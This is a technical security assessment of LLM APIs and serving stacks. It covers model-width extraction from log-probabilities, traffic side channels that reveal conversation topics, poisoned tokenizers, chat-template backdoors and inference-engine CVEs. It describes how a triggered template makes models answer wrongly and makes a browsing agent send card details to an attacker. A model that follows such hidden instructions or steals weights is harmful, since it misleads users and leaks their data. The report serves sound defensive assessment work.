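At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its length, the hidden width, tends to grow with the model's total size, and many providers keep it secret. The last layer multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

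Suppose the vocabulary has six tokens and the width is two. Token 5 then scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 for prompt A in this table.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt C, hidden vector (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| 5 | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 1 |
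| 6 | (0, −1) | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The client sees only the scores. Each score for prompt C is twice the score for A minus the score for B, so for token 5 it is 2 × 4 − 7 = 1. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B, because only two numbers determine the whole column. The table of scores therefore has rank two, so at most two of its columns are independent. In general, if the matrix H contains the hidden vectors for many prompts, the scores are Q = WH, and the rank of Q cannot exceed the hidden width. A client can find the width by collecting columns until each new one is a combination of earlier ones.

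APIs return log-probabilities instead of scores, but the two differ only by a constant within each column. Subtracting the column's average removes it.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this argument to commercial models. In practice, rounding errors make every column look slightly independent, so they looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of large singular values stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width. OpenAI's API returned only the five highest log-probabilities but accepted a logit bias, a number that the client adds to the scores of chosen tokens. The client can use a large bias to bring any token into the top five, then correct for that bias.

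The attack found the widths of two small OpenAI models: 1,024 for ada, at a cost of $1, and 2,048 for babbage, at a cost of $2. It also found the widths of two gpt-3.5-turbo models, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these last two widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. Recovering the whole final matrix, up to an unknown mixing of its columns, cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. According to the paper's text, this larger attack worked on all five models tested, but the results table indicates that the researchers did not run it on the other three, to protect the weights.

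An assessor should normally rate this leak as minor. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the final layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

### What providers restricted and what still leaks

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that providers restricted both log-probabilities and logit bias. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) states that by 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, for a handful of models and through workarounds. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) notes that APIs that return log-probabilities typically do so for at most 20 tokens at each step.

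If the client can still choose which tokens appear, a limit of 20 scores per query only increases the number of queries the attack needs. Finding a width of 4,096 requires scores for more than 4,096 tokens on each of more than 4,096 prompts. One of the 20 scores has to serve as a reference, so the client learns 19 new scores per query and needs at least 4,096² / 19 ≈ 883,000 queries.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) found that an API that hides probabilities but returns the complete ranking of tokens still reveals the model's width and an approximate final layer. The tests covered only open-weight models. On Pythia 70M, which has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the client needed rankings about 16,000 tokens long before the recovered matrix was closer to the true one than a sibling model's matrix was. Returning a short list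 therefore prevents the attack.

This result weakens one of the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed, which was to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. A client could ban the most likely token, ask again, ban the next one, and so learn the order of the tokens by likelihood. The provider can limit this by capping the length of the list. With a cap of 300, which was OpenAI's limit on biased tokens, the client would learn only the order of the 301 most likely tokens.

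Another proposed defence adds random noise to the scores, which can make the model less useful. If the noise is independent each time, a client could remove much of it by repeating a prompt and averaging the scores. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes deriving the noise from a private hash of the model's hidden values, so a repeated prompt should get the same noise. Changing only the final layer may not be enough, because *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) found a similar, approximate structure in the probabilities of longer sequences, and the final layer's low rank does not cause it.

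Probabilities can also identify the model that produced them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta showed that a model's outputs lie on a high-dimensional ellipse unique to that model. Copying the ellipse through an API is much harder than finding the model's width. They estimated that the queries would cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4-turbo's prices. The ellipse is therefore more useful for checking a model's identity than for stealing the model.

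The more serious risk for the retailer is that log-probabilities contain information about the text before them. Finlayson and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 that trained models to reconstruct a prompt from log-probabilities. If the retailer's chatbot passes log-probabilities to the browser, a shopper may be able to recover the chatbot's standing instructions. Removing the log-probabilities does not make those instructions secret, though. *From Models to Services* also reports that simple text questions reliably extract such instructions.

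### What encryption leaves visible

When an answer streams, the service sends each token or small group of tokens in a separate encrypted message. TLS, the encryption used by HTTPS, hides the content but adds only a small, constant number of bytes. The size of the encrypted message therefore reveals the size of the text inside it.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NETECHO* that DeepSeek's chatbot put 102 bytes of fixed data around each token. Its tokenizer splits "severability" into "sever" and "ability", which would produce messages of 107 and 109 bytes. An eavesdropper who subtracts 102 from each learns that a five-letter piece came before a seven-letter one. Many words fit that pattern, but a sequence of several hundred lengths matches far fewer sentences.

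Timing adds information when a model produces several tokens at once. In speculative decoding, for example, a fast method proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. Predictable text produces larger bursts of tokens because the main model accepts more of the proposals.

### Guessing a topic from packets

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise conversations about one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They trained three kinds of classifier to distinguish the two groups by the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages. A fifth of the money-laundering questions appeared only in the test, so the classifiers could not succeed by memorising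 them.

The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target subject, and recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier flags. The area summarises precision across all levels of recall, and random guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. In the paper's text, the figure for those 17 models is above 98%, but only 13 models reach that level in its table.

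Real traffic contains far fewer target conversations, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to one target conversation per 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper would find 5% to 20% of the target conversations (recall) with no false alarms (100% precision).

That projection is fragile because the test contained too few unrelated questions. A precision of 10.5% appears four times in the table for 50% recall, which is what one false alarm among about 2,343 questions would produce: 0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) = 10.5%. A test of that size would be a fifth of the Quora set. At 20% recall, one false alarm would reduce the projected precision from 100% to 4.5%. Even if the test found no false alarms in 2,343 questions, the true false-alarm rate could still be 0.13%, which would put precision at about 1.5%.

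McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading of their results and note that a real eavesdropper could collect more training data or watch the same person over several conversations. However, the target was narrow and the comparison questions covered miscellaneous subjects, so the test does not show whether a classifier could distinguish money laundering from tax fraud, for example.

### From topics to text

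NetEcho attempts to guess a conversation's topic and to reconstruct the conversation. To test topic guessing, Zhang and colleagues used ten medical and ten legal topics, such as types of contract clause. They assumed that the eavesdropper knew which application the victim was using and could collect examples by sending it similar questions. The table gives the percentage of conversations assigned to the correct topic. The last two columns use only the number of tokens in each burst, which is roughly what remains visible after padding hides the lengths.

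| Service | Medical, with lengths | Legal, with lengths | Medical, bursts only | Legal, bursts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 98.2 | 92.9 | 73.3 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek's API | 93.7 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o's API | 73.0 | 80.7 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | 92.0 | 89.2 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Simulated chatbot on a padded vLLM server | 91.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 | 64.9 |

These figures aren't comparable with Whisper Leak's. Every NetEcho conversation belonged to one of ten known topics, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time, and the classifier never had to find a rare conversation in unrelated traffic. In a harder legal test with 100 topics of very unequal size, accuracy was still 92% for the GPT-based chatbot and 80% for the API.

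To reconstruct text, NetEcho first searches the attacker's own example conversations for those whose traffic is most similar to the victim's. A language model then writes an answer whose tokens fit the observed lengths, and a second model guesses the question. The attacker sends the guesses to the real application, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's and repeats the process. For 1,200 conversations, API fees came to about $55 and the computation took some 230 hours on graphics processors.

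Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but they counted a reconstruction as successful if it was at least 50% similar to the original. In the medical test, the prompts followed a template, and the retrieved examples already had an average semantic similarity of 0.94 to the victim's prompts. The full attack raised this to 0.96 at best. In the legal test, character-level similarity for answers was 0.90 on DeepSeek's chatbot but only 0.49 on GPT-4o's API, compared with 0.42 for the retrieved examples. A reconstructed contract clause could therefore have the right standard wording but the wrong penalty or company name. The evidence for guessing topics is much stronger than for recovering such details.

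### What padding, batching and noise cost

Padding adds meaningless bytes to each message, and batching sends several tokens together. A service can also send dummy packets between the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested each defence on GPT-4o mini, a model on which they worked relatively poorly.

| Defence | Score before and after (%) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5 to 92.9 | Larger messages and a change to the stream's format |
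| Batches of five tokens | 98.2 to 94.8 | At 50 tokens per second, new text every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.02 |
| Dummy packets | 98.1 to 93.3 | Typically two to three times the traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. They may be right, but they give no precision figures for padded traffic at a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Results can also vary between data collections. The same classifier scored 91.3% on the same unpadded service in their main experiment, so the new collection changed the score more than padding did.

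Batches of five tokens worked better on most of the other models simulated, but batch size doesn't reliably predict how well the attack works. The attack scored at least 99% on Alibaba's models, which already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, but 77.5% on Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent one at a time.

NetEcho's results suggest that padding works best where the timing of tokens reveals little. Using only burst sizes, the classifier did barely better than chance on GPT-4o but still identified 54% to 78% of topics on the other systems. Accuracy stayed at about 90% or higher in four of six tests when dummy packets added 20% to the traffic, but fell to between 12% and 39% when they doubled the number of packets.

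The retailer can't rely on its provider's padding, because its own server decrypts the provider's stream, removes the padding and sends the tokens to the shopper's browser in a new encrypted stream. If the server sends them one at a time, an eavesdropper near the shopper can see their lengths again. In the NetEcho tests, the attack's accuracy on the medical topics was 73.0% for GPT-4o's API but 92.0% for a chatbot built on it. The retailer has to pad or batch its own stream, which may require changes to its web framework. Sending the complete answer at once hides the individual token lengths, but the shopper has to wait, and the total size remains visible.

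McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several did not respond. All the main measurements predate these fixes, so an assessor can't use them as current scores for those services.

### Errors, counts and debugging fields

Ordinary metadata can reveal confidential information without any statistical analysis. It may be appropriate to show a field to the company that pays for the API but not to a shopper or a contractor who reads logs.

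| Field | Risk from a client | Risk from a log reader | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | It may contain internal addresses, software versions or part of the hidden prompt | It may contain the customer's input | Give the client a short code and a random reference number, and keep details in a restricted log |
| Token counts | They reveal the length of hidden instructions and documents | They reveal the length of a customer's text after someone has deleted the text | Show exact counts to the account holder but not to end users |
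| Model identifier | An attacker can look up the version's known weaknesses | It shows which customers still use a vulnerable version | Show it to developers who need to reproduce results |
| Debugging fields | They may contain the assembled prompt, retrieved passages or filter scores | The same | Turn them off in production |
| Log-probabilities | They contain clues to the hidden prompt | They contain clues to a prompt that someone has deleted | Return and store them only when an application needs them |

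If a shopper's 50-token question produces a reported input of 2,050 tokens, the hidden instructions take up about 2,000 tokens. If a similar question about a real supplier produces 2,850, the assistant has probably retrieved an 800-token document about that supplier, even if it refuses to discuss the document. The cached-token count can also hint at what other users have sent.

Output token counts can be sensitive too. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which the number of output tokens helped reveal the language of a translation or the category a model had chosen. A log that includes these counts can therefore leak information even after the operator has removed all the text. An operator who keeps counts for capacity planning could store daily totals instead of linking each count to a customer.

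Removing every detail would create other problems. For example, developers need a specific error code to notice that Azure's filter did not run, and customers need token counts to check for false billing.

### Testing fields and packets

An assessor should first list every field the API returns to each type of account, including free, paid and administrator. From each account, the assessor sends an ordinary request, a malformed one, an overlong one, one that names a nonexistent model, one that triggers a harmless filter rule and one that makes a test tool fail. The list should cover response headers, streamed events and error bodies, because a field may appear in only one of them. The assessor also records how many log-probabilities the API returns, whether it accepts logit bias or banned tokens, and whether a client can combine these options.

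Putting a different canary in each of the system message, a retrieved document and the test tool's settings makes leaks easy to recognise. A test fails if a canary appears in a response that should not contain it, or if an account receives a field that its policy does not allow. The assessor then uses the least privileged account that can read the logs to search them for the same canaries. An assessor can test the rank argument itself on a self-hosted model with a known width. On a commercial service, the field inventory is enough to estimate the cost of an attack, and extracting the matrix would require the provider's permission.

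For the packet test, the assessor captures only their own sessions, on the connection between the user's device and the application. In the first check, which needs no classifier, the assessor makes the application stream a fixed answer with words of different lengths and compares those lengths with the message sizes. If subtracting a constant from the message sizes gives the word lengths, the stream has no effective padding.

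Measuring topic leakage takes a larger experiment. The assessor should hold out whole questions, not just some repeats of each question, and include unrelated questions on neighbouring subjects. Collecting the test data on a different day helps show whether the classifier has learned the topic or a temporary network condition. After turning on padding or batching, the assessor should retrain the classifier on the protected traffic, as a real eavesdropper would.

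The report should give the number of false alarms and unrelated test questions alongside any projected precision. As with filters, a rare target requires a very large test. If one question in 10,000 is a target and recall is 20%, confirming even 50% precision would take about 150,000 unrelated questions with no false alarms.

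## Which files and programs in the serving stack can be attacked directly?

Suppose the retailer replaces its provider with an open-weight model on its own server. It downloads the model's weights, tokenizer and chat template and loads them into an inference engine. An attacker who can edit one of these files, or send data to a badly written part of the engine, may be able to control the service without a clever prompt.

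### A tokenizer with two words mixed up

The model learned what each token id means during training, so editing the tokenizer's vocabulary file changes what the model reads. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* demonstrates this with the tokenizer of BERT, an older language model. Its vocabulary file gives "deny" the id 9772 and "allow" the id 3499. NVIDIA's security team changed the id for "deny" to 3499, and the instruction "deny all unauthorized users" then reached the model as the ids for "allow all unauthorized users". A similar edit can corrupt the output, so that the model correctly outputs the id for "deny" but the software prints "allow".

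A log that stores only text will contain the sentence the user typed, so an investigator would see a correct instruction and conclude that the model had disobeyed it. Logging the token ids helps, but only if the investigator decodes them with a clean copy of the tokenizer, because the edited copy may turn 3499 back into "deny". An attacker could also swap the two entries completely. The ids for any text would then decode to exactly what the user typed, and a test that encodes and decodes sample sentences would pass, but comparing the ids with the publisher's would still reveal the swap.

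The attacker needs write access to the model's online repository, the server's local cache or the process that builds the server's software package. Someone with that much access could often do worse damage, and NVIDIA does not report any real attack of this kind. But editing a tokenizer requires no special tools, and developers often reuse one for hundreds of derived models. An attacker can also make the software load from a different cache folder, so NVIDIA advises checking the files at runtime as well as in storage.

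### A chat template with a hidden condition

Most chat templates are programs in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. A template can therefore check a message for a phrase and output different text if the phrase is present. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues used this in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) to build a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a trigger appears.

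They edited files in GGUF, a format that packs a model's weights, tokenizer and template into one file. Model developers usually publish full-size weights, and members of the public make the smaller GGUF versions that many people run. In April 2026, Hugging Face's model hub, where anyone can publish a model, hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files. An attacker can download one, edit its template without changing the weights, and publish the result.

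If T(m) is the text that the original template produces for a conversation m, the edited template produces

T′(m) = p + T(m) if the newest user message contains the trigger,

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

Here p is the attacker's instruction, written as a system message before the operator's own. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that can be hundreds of lines long. The victim supplies the trigger, so the attacker chooses a phrase that users are likely to write anyway, such as "please answer precisely".

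In the main experiment, p was an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues asked 18 models from seven families 500 factual questions each, in four conditions: the clean and edited templates, each with and without the trigger. They repeated the test on three of the models in four inference engines. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from one of those three, Llama-3.1-8B.

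| Engine | Clean template | Clean template, trigger | Edited template | Edited template, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 96.0 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 7.2 |
| Ollama | 94.2 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 7.6 |
| vLLM | 95.6 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 4.4 |
| SGLang | 94.6 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 2.4 |

All four engines run the template as written, so switching between them offers no protection. Across the 18 models, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the edited template and its trigger were both present. Either one alone changed accuracy by 6 points on GPT-OSS-20B and by less than 4 on every other model, so a buyer who tests such a model with ordinary questions would notice nothing.

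Accuracy with the trigger ranged from 0.2% on Llama-3.1-70B to 67.6% on Qwen3-4B. Fogel and colleagues suspect that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, but they do not claim to have shown a causal link. The Llama results fit this idea: accuracy fell steadily as model size increased, from 19.2% on the smallest model to 0.2% on the largest.

In another test, p contained an instruction to include a web address that an attacker might control. No model did so without the trigger. With it, the average success rate was about 90% for a visible link, 81% for one hidden in an HTML comment and 67% for one in encoded form. The last two averages probably rest on far fewer independent tests than the stated samples of 100 and 200 questions. All 18 rates for hidden links are multiples of 5% and all 18 for encoded links are multiples of 20%, which would be very unlikely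 with samples that large.

Results for agents varied more. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 68.9% of episodes with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often disregarded the hidden instruction after reasoning, or ran out of tokens. On Agent Security Bench, the trigger raised the success rate from 3.5% to 83.0% on Mistral-8B, but only from 15.0% to 33.5% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 7.0% to 15.8% on Qwen3-8B. In a demonstration, a web-browsing agent sent test card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as normal.

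Most of the defences that Fogel and colleagues tried on the agents made little difference. One cut the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. These defences all try to separate untrusted data from instructions in the prompt, but the edited template adds its text as an instruction. Removing unapproved links from answers and checking permissions before each tool call still work, because neither depends on where the instruction came from.

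Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face, which scanned them for known malware, unsafe data formats and suspicious binary content. None of the scanners raised a warning, because none was designed to read templates. In June 2025, Hugging Face told the researchers that it did not consider this a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for templates that check a user's message for a fixed phrase and then add a system instruction, but an attacker could disguise that pattern.

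### When rendering a template runs code

A hidden instruction works only if the model follows it. A template can do more harm if the engine lets it call ordinary Python functions, so a well-designed engine renders templates in a sandbox that blocks such calls.

If an operator loaded a malicious GGUF model file into SGLang, a request to the reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query, could run the file author's code on the server because the endpoint did not use a sandbox. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, published the flaw as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026. It recommended a sandboxed renderer and had received no response from SGLang's maintainers.

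Wiz's AI-generated page *CVE-2026-5760* lists 0.5.11 as the first fixed version of SGLang and 29 April as the date of the fix. Operators should confirm both in SGLang's own code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) lists a single code revision as affected, not a range of versions, so a scanner that matches version numbers against it could miss a vulnerable server.

Both llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running models, and vLLM had needed fixes for the same class of flaw (The Hacker News, 2026). Of these template attacks, a sandbox fully prevents only code execution. Hidden conditions use only ordinary template features, so they work even on a fully patched engine.

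### One unsafe pattern in many engines

Large inference engines run as several processes, often on several machines, that exchange messages. Many used ZeroMQ, a messaging library, with pickle, a Python format for storing objects. Pickled data contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the data. Anyone who can send a pickled message to such an engine can therefore run code on it.

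Lumelsky (2025), in *ShadowMQ*, traced this combination through engines from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others. Meta had patched its Llama framework in October 2024, but other projects contained nearly identical code. According to The Hacker News, at least some of it was copied directly: a comment in SGLang's file credits vLLM, and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. The attacker had to reach the internal message port, which required no authentication.

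By November 2025, NVIDIA had fixed TensorRT-LLM in version 0.18.2, and Modular had fixed Max Server. vLLM had made a newer engine the default without fixing the old one, so operators still running the old engine remained exposed. Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve was unpatched, and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

SGLang's later vulnerabilities show how hard it is to remove such a pattern one instance at a time. In March 2026, CERT/CC described two more message ports that loaded pickle data without authentication, one in the system that generates images and other media and one in a system that splits work between machines. Attackers could exploit each one only if the operator had turned on that feature, and version 0.5.10 fixed both. CERT/CC then reported CVE-2026-7301, another such port in the media system's scheduler. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability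 through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described a fourth, in an optional backup feature, which had no patch at publication.

Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws, again without patches. One let an attacker get past a list of forbidden pickle operations because the list was incomplete. SGLang's maintainers had begun moving to msgpack, a format that holds only data, but the setting SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC still defaulted to true. CERT/CC advises operators to set it to false and keep the service's internal interfaces off untrusted networks.

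### Images, videos and model files

Media decoders are often written in languages that let a mistake overwrite memory. In vLLM, an attacker could combine two faults to take control of the server. When a client sent an invalid image, vLLM returned the image library's error message, which contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where it is. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) estimates that the leaked address reduced the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then send the URL of a malicious video, which made a decoder write past the end of its buffer.

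The flaw affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that deployments without a video model are unaffected. It also warns that vLLM requires no authentication by default, and that an attacker could reach the flaw through one route even if the operator had set an API key.

Before version 0.17.1, Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, had a flaw (CVE-2026-7482) that let a malicious model file expose the server's memory. A GGUF file records the size of each block of weights, and Ollama used that figure without checking it when converting the file. If the recorded size was larger than the actual data, Ollama read past the end of the data and saved the adjacent memory in the new model. The Hacker News explains that an attacker could upload such a file, trigger the conversion and have the server send the result to a registry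 the attacker controlled. The stolen memory might include API keys and other users' conversations. The attack requires network access to Ollama's interface, which has no built-in authentication.

The Hacker News reports that over 300,000 servers are likely affected. Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 publicly reachable Ollama servers on 4 July 2026, including any that had already been patched. The two figures may differ in date and method, but the larger one does not show how many servers are open to attack today.

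### Schemas and patterns that use up the server

A client can also exhaust a server with a schema, if the service lets clients supply one. Before an engine can restrict the model's output to a schema, it must convert the schema into rules for which tokens may come next. In some designs, a short text pattern can force the engine to track every combination of two kinds of character over the last n positions, which takes 2^n states. Deep nesting can cause similar growth. An engine that stores every converted schema can also run out of memory or disk space if a client changes one field name in each request.

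In CVE-2025-48887, a flaw in vLLM's tool-call parser, the slow regular expression was part of vLLM's code, and an attacker could influence only the text it searched. A client that can supply its own regular expressions controls both the expression and the text. The retailer's shoppers cannot supply their own if the chatbot's code contains a fixed schema, but customers of a general-purpose API often can.

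An operator can limit a schema's length, nesting and repetition, and cap the space for stored schemas. The conversion should run in a separate process with time and memory limits. If it runs in the engine's main loop, one slow schema can hold up every tenant, much as a single client did in the GRIEF tests.

### Why severity scores mislead

The usual severity scale runs from 0 to 10, and the score describes a flaw in general, not its effect on a particular server.

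| Flaw | Score | What the attacker needs | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang templates, CVE-2026-5760 | 9.8 | An operator who loads the attacker's model, and a request to the reranking endpoint | 0.5.11, according to Wiz |
| TensorRT-LLM messages, CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8 | Access to an internal message port | 0.18.2 |
| vLLM video, CVE-2026-22778 | 9.8 | A server that offers a video model | 0.14.1 |
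| Ollama model files, CVE-2026-7482 | 9.1 | Access to Ollama's interface | 0.17.1 |
| vLLM tool-call parser, CVE-2025-48887 | 6.5 | Control over text that the affected parser reads | 0.9.0 |

Of the two flaws with a score of 9.8, one lets an outsider attack a video server directly, while the SGLang flaw does nothing until the operator loads a malicious model. If the retailer's assistant handles only text and loads models from one trusted source, perhaps neither is urgent. The parser flaw has the lowest score in the table, but it could take the assistant offline for everyone.

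The same flaw can also receive different scores, as EchoLeak did. The original flaw in Meta's framework has scores of 6.3 and 9.3. Scores also don't measure how likely an attack is. Wiz gives an estimated probability of exploitation below 1% for the SGLang template flaw, even though demonstration code is public. An assessor should therefore report the preconditions for an attack and whether the server meets them, and include the score as supporting information.

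### What a customer can test

A customer of a closed API cannot read the provider's files or software versions and has no right to scan the provider's internal ports.

| Weakness | Customer of a closed API | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Edited tokenizer or template | Send fixed prompts regularly and look for changes in the token count | Compare the files and token ids with a trusted copy |
| Template that runs code | No safe test | Check the engine's version and its use of a sandbox |
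| Pickle messages | No test without the provider's permission | List open ports and optional features |
| Media decoding | Send a slightly damaged image and read the error | Check versions and test in an isolated copy |
| Costly schemas | Check that the documented limits apply, one request at a time | Test the limits under load in an isolated copy |

A changed token count is only a hint, because providers also update their templates for ordinary reasons. Some changes, such as swapping two single-token words, don't affect the count. The image test is more conclusive, because an error that contains a memory address or an internal file path is a failure even if the attacker has no second flaw to combine it with. For the rest, a customer can ask for evidence, such as the provider's patching deadlines and independent test results.

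### Checking the files

An operator should record a SHA-256 hash of every tokenizer, template and weight file, and check the files the engine loads against those hashes each time it starts. The operator should store the hashes where the serving software can't write to them, since an attacker who can replace both a file and its hash will pass the check. Signing a file also proves who approved it.

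A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the operator approved it, but the file may have been malicious from the start. The operator therefore has to compare the file's chat template with the one in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and shows any lines that differ. It also returns an error code when the templates don't match, so an automated deployment can stop.

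Fogel and colleagues warn that this would produce too many false alarms across a whole hub, because many organisations customise templates for good reasons. In one of their tests, for example, a template that marked user text as untrusted, combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, raised the average refusal rate for malicious requests from 61% to 73%. A single operator has an easier task, because someone can review each difference once, approve it and record the hash of the approved version.

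As a second check, the operator can run a fixed set of known conversations, with system messages, tool calls and tool results, through the production software and compare every token id with those from a trusted copy. This catches accidental changes, and it catches an edited vocabulary entry if the conversations include that word. To cover the remaining entries, the operator can compare the whole vocabulary, which takes seconds. But a template edited to include a hidden condition produces identical text unless a conversation contains the trigger, so someone also has to read the template's code.

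### Checking the programs

A list of software versions should include the media decoders and template library as well as the engine, and should record which optional features are on and which keys are set. Two of the SGLang flaws that CERT/CC published on 30 July depended on which keys were set. One endpoint returned the server's API keys to anyone who asked when only an administrator's key was configured, and an attacker could copy the model's weights when no keys were set.

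The assessor finds exposed ports by listing every port on which the server accepts connections, then trying each one from the internet, the office network and a neighbouring server. Only the public API should answer from the internet, and only the engine's own machines should reach its message ports. A program without built-in authentication, such as Ollama, needs an authenticating proxy in front of it. A gateway can serve as this proxy, though gateways such as LiteLLM have had security flaws too.

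Fuzzing can find unreported parser faults. The assessor feeds altered model files, images, videos and schemas to an isolated copy of the engine that has no network access and no real customer data. Time and memory limits make exhaustion easy to recognise. A clean result covers only the code that the test reached. Ibrahim and colleagues ran more than 12 million tests on GGUF parsing in 24 hours without a crash, but Ollama's flaw was in a later step, when the program converted the weights. The assessor should therefore load and convert each file completely, using a build of the engine that reports invalid memory access, because reading past the end of a buffer often causes no crash.

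## How far must a client trust a gateway or router?

A client that uses a gateway trusts it with the whole conversation. The client's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, so the gateway can read every prompt, answer and password, and can rewrite a tool call while keeping its format valid. Xie, Wu and colleagues explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) that the client can't tell whether it received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

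Researchers also call gateways routers or relays, particularly when the operator resells access to other companies' models. Resellers often buy from other resellers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a chain of four intermediaries, each of which can read and change everything that passes through it. The client configures only the nearest one and can't see the rest.

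The operator of a gateway or router may be honest but run flawed software that lets an attacker in, or may be dishonest. Patches and permission checks keep attackers out, but they don't stop an operator who wants to alter the traffic.

### LiteLLM's record in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many companies host themselves. It typically stores a company's keys for all its model providers, so a single flaw in the gateway can expose every key.

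On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM reports that they were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, the company that first alerted PyPI, reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that they stole credentials and could spread through clusters of servers. LiteLLM suspects that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in its release process. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes the attack to dependency confusion, which tricks an installer into fetching the wrong package. LiteLLM's account is probably more reliable because it comes from the team that investigated. Users of the official Docker image, a ready-made installation, were not affected because it fixed the exact version of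 each dependency.

In April, LiteLLM disclosed CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in two endpoints that let users test a tool server before saving it. Through either endpoint, a user could name a program for LiteLLM to start on its own machine. According to the project's advisory, reproduced by GCVE (2026), LiteLLM checked only for a valid key and not for the user's role, so an employee with the lowest level of access could run commands on the gateway. Version 1.83.7 restricted both endpoints to administrators, a rule that already applied to saving a tool server.

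In June, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies until 22 June to deal with it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* adds that a separate flaw in Starlette, the web framework under LiteLLM, could let an attacker exploit the LiteLLM flaw without a key. Nobody had published details of the attacks, so it is unclear whether they used both flaws.

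On 13 October, the security company Check Point published two more flaws, which LiteLLM had already fixed by mid-April. In CVE-2026-35029, the endpoint for changing LiteLLM's settings did not check for the administrator role, so any logged-in user could load their own code or take over another account. Version 1.83.0 added the check (OSV, 2026). CVE-2026-59823 let a user redirect the gateway's requests to another server and so obtain provider keys. LiteLLM rejected requests that set a new provider address in either of two parameters, but it did not look inside a third, user_config. Version 1.83.9 fixed this.

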